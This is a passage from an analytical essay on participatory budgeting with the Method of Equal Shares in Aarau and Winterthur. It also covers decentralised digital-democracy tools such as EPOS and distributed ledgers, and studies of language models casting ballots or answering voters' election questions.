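The students recommended formats that they found expressive, and ease of use made almost no difference to their recommendations. However, Yang and colleagues also describe an online study by Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, with more than 1,800 people, in which approving up to five projects scored best on both ease and expressiveness. Each participant used only one format, so they could not compare it with a more expressive one. Voters in a real city can't either, so the case for complicated ballots is weaker than the students' recommendations suggest.

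The format also had little effect on who won. Five of the six formats gave the projects similar shares of the vote, and only unlimited approval stood out. Switching between aggregation rules changed the winners more. This supports the 2023 paper's claim that counting matters, but it suggests that reformers should worry about the aggregation rule before the ballot. (The students did not try quadratic voting.)

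In the other half of the experiment, Yang and colleagues showed the students two outcomes based on simulated votes, one from the Greedy rule and one from Equal Shares, without naming the rules. On a five-point scale, the students rated the fairness of the Greedy outcome at 2.99 and that of the Equal Shares outcome at 3.61. Students who would have gained more from the Greedy outcome tended to rate it as fairer, but the corresponding link for Equal Shares was not significant.

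Each student then received one of three explanations. The fairness rating of Equal Shares rose by 0.49 points after a description of how the two rules work, by 0.17 after a graph of how much simulated voters gained from each outcome, and by 0.33 after a comparison of spending on districts and topics with the voters' preferences. The comparison also lowered the rating of the Greedy rule. Yet only 49% of the students who read the description said they understood Equal Shares well, while 87% said so of the Greedy rule.

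The students were young and educated, and the votes were simulated, so nobody lost a project they had campaigned for. The results table also highlighted each project's district and topic, which may have drawn attention to the strengths of Equal Shares.

### What happened in Aarau

In June 2023 Aarau let its residents distribute 50,000 francs. They had proposed more than 161 ideas, of which 33 reached the ballot. The cheapest cost 500 francs and the most expensive, a water playground, cost 25,000. All 33 would have cost about 247,000 francs, roughly five times the budget. Based on early results from Zurich, the city used Equal Shares and gave each voter 10 points to spread over at least three projects. Voters could still put eight points on one project and one on each of two others, but Pournaras reports that few did.

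Equal Shares funded 17 projects, while the Greedy rule would have funded 7 from the same ballots. Equal Shares rejected the third and sixth most popular projects, which were expensive, and funded 12 cheaper ones instead. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, a summary on a website about Equal Shares, the winning projects came from every district. The Greedy rule would have funded only projects in the centre and projects for the whole city.

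The number of winning projects slightly overstates the advantage of Equal Shares, because seventeen small projects need not be worth more than seven large ones. A better measure is the share of voters who got something they wanted, which Pournaras puts at 75% under Equal Shares and 50% under the Greedy rule. By the end of 2024, the residents and the city had completed 9 of the 17 projects.

Few people took part. The evaluation lists 1,703 voters and 14,310 eligible people, or about 12%, while Yang and colleagues earlier gave rounder figures of about 1,800 voters and 22,000 residents. Only 1,330 of the 1,703 voters came from Aarau, so the strict turnout was closer to 9%. Equal Shares cannot correct for this, because it divides the money only among those who vote, which in Aarau came to about 29 francs each. Pournaras replies that Zurich, a much larger city, attracted a similar number of voters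 in 2021, and also explores using AI to stand in for people who abstain. The comparison shows that Aarau did well for a budgeting vote, but a result that is proportional among voters can still represent the city badly.

### Did voters come to prefer the rule?

Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues surveyed people before and after the vote (*Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, 2025). The share who preferred Equal Shares to the Greedy rule rose from 54% to 80%, and the share who found it fairer rose from 45% to 89%. The team reports that even people whose projects lost came to favour Equal Shares, and considers this strong evidence of its legitimacy.

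The survey before the vote had 3,593 respondents and the one after it had only 808, a drop of 78%. The smallest group whose answers the team could link had 252 people. People who lost interest in the process or resented it had little reason to fill in another questionnaire, so the second survey probably overstates approval.

The questions also changed. Before the vote, people judged an invented case with five voters and five projects. Afterwards, they judged Aarau's actual results. Two of the three outcomes they could choose from came from versions of Equal Shares, so even someone choosing at random would usually have picked one. The final figure of 89% is too high for chance alone, but the size of the rise is hard to interpret.

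Pournaras and colleagues also claim causal evidence that citizens prefer proportional methods, partly because of democratic values such as altruism and compromise. They had no comparison city where people voted under the Greedy rule and answered the same questions. Their models use personal traits to predict who changed their mind, but this doesn't show that the traits caused the change. The measure of compromise is also partly circular, because it depends on people's views of the counting methods. The team identified "compromising" people by asking which method would make them accept a result in which none of their projects won.

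The team had an interest in the result as well. It helped design the process it evaluated, and four of its seven members had also written the 2023 paper. Dominik Peters, one of the inventors of Equal Shares, is a co-author of the Zurich study. This matters little for the comparison of 17 projects with 7, since anyone with the ballots can repeat the count. But the team chose the survey questions and decided how to classify the answers, so an outside group should repeat the surveys.

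Low stakes may explain some of the goodwill. The budget was about 3.50 francs per eligible person, and people accept losing a playground more easily than losing a school. People in Aarau who preferred the Greedy rule still found Equal Shares complicated after reading an explanation. Others moved towards Equal Shares once they saw the results, and the explanation added little. This is convenient for a city, which can win support for the rule without getting people to understand it. But "Democracy by Design" treats transparency as a foundation of trust, and people who don't understand a rule have to rely on someone else to check the count.

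### Popular projects that lose

The most serious complaint about Equal Shares is that a project can lose to others with fewer votes. Its defenders can point to the example with nine voters, where B loses to C because B's supporters have already spent most of their money on A. Supporters of an expensive project that would serve the whole city may find this less persuasive, especially if no other project they voted for has won.

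Aarau was too small to show which projects generally lose out under Equal Shares, so Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?*, used that rule to recount 345 past budgeting votes, all held under the Greedy rule. The average share of spending fell most for public space (7 percentage points), urban greenery (6) and public transport (5), while it rose for welfare, education and culture. In a wider set of 811 votes, the projects most at risk of losing out were among the four most popular on the ballot.

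These results are another example of conflicting values. A city that adopts Equal Shares to promote equality may fund less greenery, which would hurt sustainability. Pournaras suggests dividing large projects into stages and voting on each. This could work for a network of bicycle lanes, because each lane is useful on its own. It is riskier for a bridge, which is useless until it is finished, because voters might refuse to pay for the second half.

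A recount also assumes that people would have proposed the same projects and voted the same way under a different rule. The organisers in Aarau told people in advance that cheaper projects would need fewer votes, and the average proposal there was for a 48.4% smaller share of the budget than a typical proposal under the Greedy rule. Maharjan and her colleagues therefore looked at Aarau and Wieliczka in Poland, which also used Equal Shares in 2023.

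In these two towns, public space, urban greenery and sport lost less than the recounts had suggested, and culture and education gained less. People who know the rule seem to adapt their proposals to it. But two towns are too few to separate the effect of the rule from other differences between them. Wieliczka's programme was also called "Green Million", so green projects presumably had an advantage there.

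### From Poland to Winterthur

Świecie, another Polish town, also adopted Equal Shares in 2023, and Pournaras lists Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland among the later users. These cases show that ordinary administrations can run the method, but they do not replicate the finding about legitimacy, which is still based on data from Aarau and the Zurich students.

Winterthur changed the method most. Each year, a private foundation there invites about forty residents, chosen by lot, to distribute roughly 400,000 francs to cultural projects. Yang and Scheurer (2025) describe the 2025 round in *Komitee Equal Shares*. In that round, 38 residents considered 121 proposals and gave 378,901 francs to 43 of them. That is almost 10,000 francs per participant, so the method can be used with much higher stakes than in Aarau. However, the participants were spending a foundation's money,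 and Scheurer works for it.

The residents first agreed on eight "impact fields", the kinds of benefit they wanted from the money, and weighted each one. They then assessed the proposals in groups, one field at a time, before distributing points as individuals. The algorithm gave notional budgets to both the individuals and the fields, and a project won if the budgets of the individuals and fields supporting it could together cover its cost. This process comes closer than Aarau's ballot to the procedure that Helbing and colleagues recommend for collective intelligence, because people deliberate before they vote.

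Each funded project also came with a "voting receipt" that showed how much individuals and the impact fields had each paid toward its cost. The receipt is a practical answer to the complaint about complexity, since participants can check a decision without following the whole algorithm. But these residents attended several sessions, whereas most people who vote on a phone will spend a few minutes on it. A city that copied the design would also have to decide how much of the budget to assign to the groups, which equal shares among individuals cannot determine.

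## Personal digital assistants and distributed ledgers

The residents in Winterthur needed several sessions to assess 121 proposals, and few people can spend that long on every public decision. Helbing and colleagues want software called personal digital assistants to do part of the work. Each assistant advises a citizen and coordinates with other citizens' assistants, using settings the citizen chooses. They give four reasons for building them. Decisions now draw on more data than people can process unaided, and many involve controversy and misinformation. Too few people take part, especially in citizen assemblies and participatory budgeting. Citizens may also lack the time and interest to study every question that affects them.

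An assistant needs a lot of information about its owner to be useful, and whoever runs it could use that information to manipulate people or discriminate against them. Helbing and colleagues therefore require that citizens choose the assistant's parameters and the options it may consider, and that personal data stay on citizens' own devices. The assistants would share only totals or data protected by methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise, and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. They would coordinate with one another instead of through a central operator. Citizens could reject the advice, and the software would learn from each rejection.

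A personal digital assistant that learns from its owner's rejections will probably suggest fewer unfamiliar ideas over time, which would reduce the diversity that Helbing and colleagues want to protect.

### Nervousnet, Smart Agora and DIAS

Helbing and colleagues present four open-source programs as examples. Nervousnet, the most general, collects data from a phone's sensors and stores them on the phone without passing them to third parties. The owner decides which data it records and how often.

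Smart Agora turns places in a city into polling stations. It collects votes, survey answers and sensor data by phone, and it can require voters to prove that they are near the site of a proposed project or have attended a local assembly. Helbing and colleagues expect this to produce better-informed decisions. But standing near a site is poor evidence that someone understands the project, and the requirement would exclude many people who are ill or care for someone at home. A city that accepts "one person one vote" should probably offer site visits to inform voters, but not require them for voting.

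DIAS lets a network of users calculate totals, averages and rankings without a central server. The users' devices exchange summaries of local data, and each device calculates the result itself, much as the riders' phones did in the earlier bus-rating example. The result stays up to date when people change their answers or leave the network.

The 2023 paper describes how these three programs work, but it gives no user numbers and no evidence that they improved a decision.

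### How EPOS coordinates choices

EPOS, the fourth program, comes closest to the full idea of an assistant. It deals with choices that affect one another, such as when to charge an electric car. Each owner's software agent starts with several possible plans and a measure of how inconvenient each one is. The agents form a tree and add up their chosen plans from bottom to top, then pass the total back down. In the next round, each agent selects the plan that best balances the common goal against its owner's inconvenience. The rounds continue until the choices stop changing.

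Suppose four neighbours share a cable, and each has a car that needs one hour of charging. All four prefer the first hour to the second. The strain on the cable grows faster than the number of cars, so the common goal is to keep the sum of the squares low. Each agent minimises

$$S_i = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + w_i d_i$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the numbers of cars charging in each hour. The discomfort $d_i$ is 0 for the first hour and 1 for the second, and owner $i$ gives it the weight $w_i$. In this example, every weight is 1 and the tree is a chain that runs from Dora at the bottom through Carl and Bea to Anna at the top.

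In the first round everyone gets the first hour, so the total is four cars and none. In the second round the agents choose again from the bottom up, taking into account any changes below them:

| Owner | Score for first hour | Score for second hour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 16 | 11 | Second hour |
| Carl | 10 | 9 | Second hour |
| Bea | 8 | 11 | First hour |
| Anna | 8 | 11 | First hour |

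The cars end up split two and two, and another round changes nothing. In a tree with branches, agents on different branches could move too many cars at once, so the agents above them also need a way to cancel some of the changes.

All four neighbours want the same thing equally, so Dora and Carl give way only because they are at the bottom of the chain. If Dora sets her weight to 7, her agent keeps the first hour, and Carl and Bea have to move. Dora may work nights and really need the car early, or she may have exaggerated. If she offers only one plan, her agent can never move her. The condition that citizens set their own parameters and options therefore rewards people who are stubborn or dishonest.

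Helbing and colleagues list fairness, efficiency and comfort among the goals of EPOS and note that these can conflict. But a rule that equalises discomfort relies on people reporting their discomfort honestly. The neighbours could change the order of the chain every night, so that each moves about half the time. They could also give everyone the same number of discomfort points per month, much as Aarau gave each voter ten points.

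The tree has a privacy problem too. Dora's agent is at the bottom, so the total it sends to Carl's agent contains only Dora's plan. Without encryption or noise, Carl could find out when Dora's car is at home.

EPOS is useful because a large group has too many combinations of plans to check. If 1,000 owners have ten plans each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. EPOS looks for a good combination without collecting everyone's plans in one place, though it can't guarantee finding the best one. Helbing and colleagues say researchers have applied it to electric cars, bike-sharing stations, household energy, traffic and other areas, but give no figures from this work.

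### From traffic lights to democratic organisation

EPOS also makes it easier to judge the paper's expectation that the success of self-organising traffic lights will extend to democratic organisation. EPOS and the traffic lights both need a common measure of success from the start. The neighbours with electric cars accept the sum of squares as that measure because all of them lose if the cable fails. A traffic engineer can program lights to reduce waiting times. Decentralisation changes who calculates the solution, but the goal is already in the program.

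Even in traffic management, people disagree about the goal when the question is broad enough. Helbing and colleagues criticize cities for designing streets for cars at peak hours and excluding other uses for most of the day. They want streets whose use can change with demand. Suppose a street could hold either delivery vans or café tables at three in the afternoon. A system that measures only vehicle delays will always favour the vans, however well its parts coordinate. Residents have to decide how much the tables matter, because they can't learn that from local feedback about delays.

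Pournaras and colleagues go further and question whether anyone should optimise social systems at all. They write that pluralistic approaches, in which solutions evolve together, can sometimes perform "better than optimal". A result can be better than optimal only if someone judges it by goals that the optimiser left out, and people with different values will disagree about which goals to add. The traffic lights are good evidence that a city can pursue an agreed goal without central control. This evidence supports using assistants after a vote, for example to schedule shared cars or rooms, but gives no reason to think that assistants could replace the vote.

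### Distributed ledgers and token voting

Helbing and colleagues propose distributed ledgers to give users a record they can trust when software has no central operator. The computers that share the record follow a common procedure for adding to it, which makes it hard for anyone to change an old entry unnoticed. A ledger can also run smart contracts, which are programs that apply agreed rules automatically. In a budgeting vote, a smart contract could count the ballots and release the money to the winners.

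A distributed ledger has a fairly small advantage over simpler methods in a case like Aarau, where anyone with the anonymous ballots can repeat the count. It would mainly make it harder for the operator to alter ballots before publishing them. It would not prove that the entries were true, which matters for FIN4+, an incentive system that Helbing and colleagues describe as a way to promote sustainability with several kinds of reward instead of money alone. If the system rewards people for planting trees, a ledger can preserve the claim that someone planted one, but somebody still has to check that they did.

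Helbing and colleagues stress that the same technology can support opposite designs. A ledger can be closed and controlled by a few organisations, or open for anyone to help run. A central authority can issue electronic identities, or individuals can create their own. They acknowledge that neither kind of identity settles how to identify citizens or when this is necessary. Elections require some way to identify voters, because a person with ten accounts could otherwise vote ten times.

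Many open ledgers avoid the problem by allocating votes per token instead of per person. Someone who buys more tokens gets more votes, which conflicts with equality. Quadratic voting does not help, because a holder who spreads 10,000 tokens over 100 accounts gets 1,000 votes instead of 100.

"Democracy by Design" warns that a system that looks fair and decentralised may become more centralised over time. Power can become concentrated among those who run the underlying infrastructure, and they may then change the rules. A related problem has since arisen in token voting. In July 2024 a group of large token holders at Compound, a lending service governed by token votes, narrowly passed a proposal to move about $24 million of Compound's tokens into an investment vault that the group had designed. Everyone could see the votes on the ledger, but holders with more tokens had more voting power.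 The group dropped the plan after other holders protested.

Helbing and colleagues suggest that ledgers could reduce how much citizens need to trust governments, which would then make sure that the ledgers stay decentralised. Citizens would still have to trust governments to do this, so the proposal mostly shifts the need for trust instead of removing it.

### Language models as stand-in voters

The 2023 paper does not discuss language models. Unlike EPOS, they can read a long ballot and discuss it with a voter in ordinary language. They can also fill in the ballot. In *Generative AI voting* (2024; published in *EPJ Data Science* in 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested how closely such ballots match those of real people.

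They gave six language models descriptions of voters, including age, education, political views and, for Aarau, the kinds of project each person favoured, and asked the models to vote as those people would. The voter data came from three sources: American election surveys from 2012, 2016 and 2020, a hypothetical five-project ballot filled in by 3,314 people in Aarau, and the real Aarau vote, for which 505 voters had supplied enough information. The 363 "real-world voting elections" mentioned in the abstract are combinations of these data with different models, ballot formats and aggregation rules.

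The match with individual choices was 84.5% in the American elections, 28% on the five-project ballot and under 6% on the real ballot with 33 projects. These figures are not directly comparable, because guessing is right half the time when there are only two options. The descriptions could also include the voter's party, which would make the American choices easier to predict. A conventional neural network did slightly better than the language models. All six models are well behind those of late 2026, so newer ones might do better. But even a perfect model would lack information on preferences that the survey never asked about.

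The winners matched much better than the ballots did. Under the Method of Equal Shares and another proportional rule, the match between outcomes averaged about 70%, 31.6% higher than under the Greedy rule. The advantage fell to 22.8% when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners. Pournaras presents this as evidence that fair voting methods are a "safeguard" against the risks of AI.

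Majumdar and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that cheap projects need little support under Equal Shares and so keep winning when the voters or their choices change. In Aarau, 84% of the winners would still have won if 80% of the voters had stayed at home. With a rule this stable, many ballots can be wrong without changing the result much, but this doesn't show that the models represented anyone well. The stability also means that a voter's ballot may make less difference than the voter thinks.

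Majumdar and colleagues then tested whether AI could stand in for people who don't vote. Real abstainers leave no ballots to compare, so the researchers removed voters who resembled likely abstainers because of low engagement, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions. This reduced the match with the original outcome, and they measured how much of that loss AI ballots recovered. For example, if removing people lowers the match from 100% to 80% and AI ballots raise it to 90%, the recovery is 50%. In a group of 252 voters, they replaced 94 of the 126 people with low engagement. Under Equal Shares, this recovered up to 50% more of the loss than replacing randomly chosen voters did.

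That result is modest, since the AI ballots restored fewer than two winning projects on average, and they also removed one that should not have won. The people in the test had also voted and answered a survey, so they may differ a lot from residents who did neither. Majumdar and colleagues have in mind people who want to take part but face obstacles, and say they do not advocate replacing people who choose to abstain. For people who face obstacles, an assistant that explained the ballot and left the choice to them would meet the 2023 paper's conditions better than one that voted in their place.

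### Chatbots before the 2026 midterms

Voters have already begun to use general chatbots as advisers, before the assistants that Helbing and colleagues describe are available. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another survey found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information (cited in Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Its question was broader, which may explain part of the difference.

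The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, using common search questions about 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of a sample of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. If each of the 12% in the poll asked one such question, about 0.7% of adults would have received a potentially misleading answer. That small share could matter in a close race if the errors affected one side more than the other.

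Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. McQue (2026) reports the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Questions about voting led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

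Chatbots seem particularly weak on local detail. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county. One guide included a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and another listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites whose content also appeared to be AI-generated. This is discouraging for participatory budgeting, where a chatbot would have even less published information about each project.

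### Company models and the paper's conditions

A better-informed chatbot would still fail several of the paper's conditions. Users can tell it what they value, but the company that provides it trains the model and writes its basic instructions. Users' conversations usually go to the company's computers. The company also decides how to use the advice that users reject to improve the model, if it does so at all. A model that runs on a citizen's own device would keep conversations off the company's computers, but the citizen would still depend on whoever trained it.

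The condition about coordination matters because millions of people who consult the same model may receive the same mistake, and adding up their votes will not cancel it out. These people are also no longer searching independently. Answers that vary between users can cause trouble too. In Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, the political scientist Adam Berinsky warns voters not to treat AI as a neutral source, although his team considers it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

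Even an assistant that meets all the conditions nudges its owner. Helbing and colleagues say it can rank options by the owner's personal values, and some option has to come first. Because the ranking uses personal data, it resembles big nudging quite closely. They differ in who holds the data and who sets the goal, so the conditions are the main thing separating a good assistant from the systems the paper condemns.

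Helbing's example of acceptable guidance is satellite navigation, where the driver first enters a destination. An assistant for Aarau's ballot could similarly ask what the voter cares about before ranking the projects, then show how the ranking changes with the answers. This is harder with EPOS, because the recommended plan also reflects the common goal. The assistant should therefore show which plan suits its owner best and how much the needs of others changed the recommendation. But the experiments with openly persuasive chatbots showed that disclosure alone does not prevent strong influence.

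### AI-generated participation

Assistants could also overwhelm the democratic process they are meant to support. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that AI makes it cheaper to draft citizens' initiatives, gather signatures and tailor messages to individuals. Initiatives may then become more frequent while deliberation weakens. In his hypothetical 2029 scenario, a secretly funded campaign uses AI to write a harsh immigration law, collect the signatures and fill online forums with fake supporters. The law passes with 58% of the vote. His proposed remedies include watermarks on AI content, independent audits and AI platforms run in the public interest.

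The argument about effort doesn't depend on the fictional scenario. A signature requirement works as a filter partly because campaigners must persuade many people to help them. If software does most of that work, the same number of signatures is weaker evidence of public concern. The threat to Polis is more direct, since a few hundred fake accounts that vote alike could appear on its map as a group of citizens.

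Identity checks help against fake accounts. Pournaras reports that voters in Aarau proved their eligibility with a scrambled code made from their social security number, which protected their privacy. But such a check cannot stop real residents from submitting large numbers of AI-written proposals. If each of Aarau's 14,310 eligible people had an assistant draft three ideas, the city would receive about 43,000, compared with a little over 161 in 2023. Even one idea per person would be far too many for the organisers to read, so residents would need AI to sort the proposals. Whoever set the sorting criteria would then largely determine what reached the ballot.
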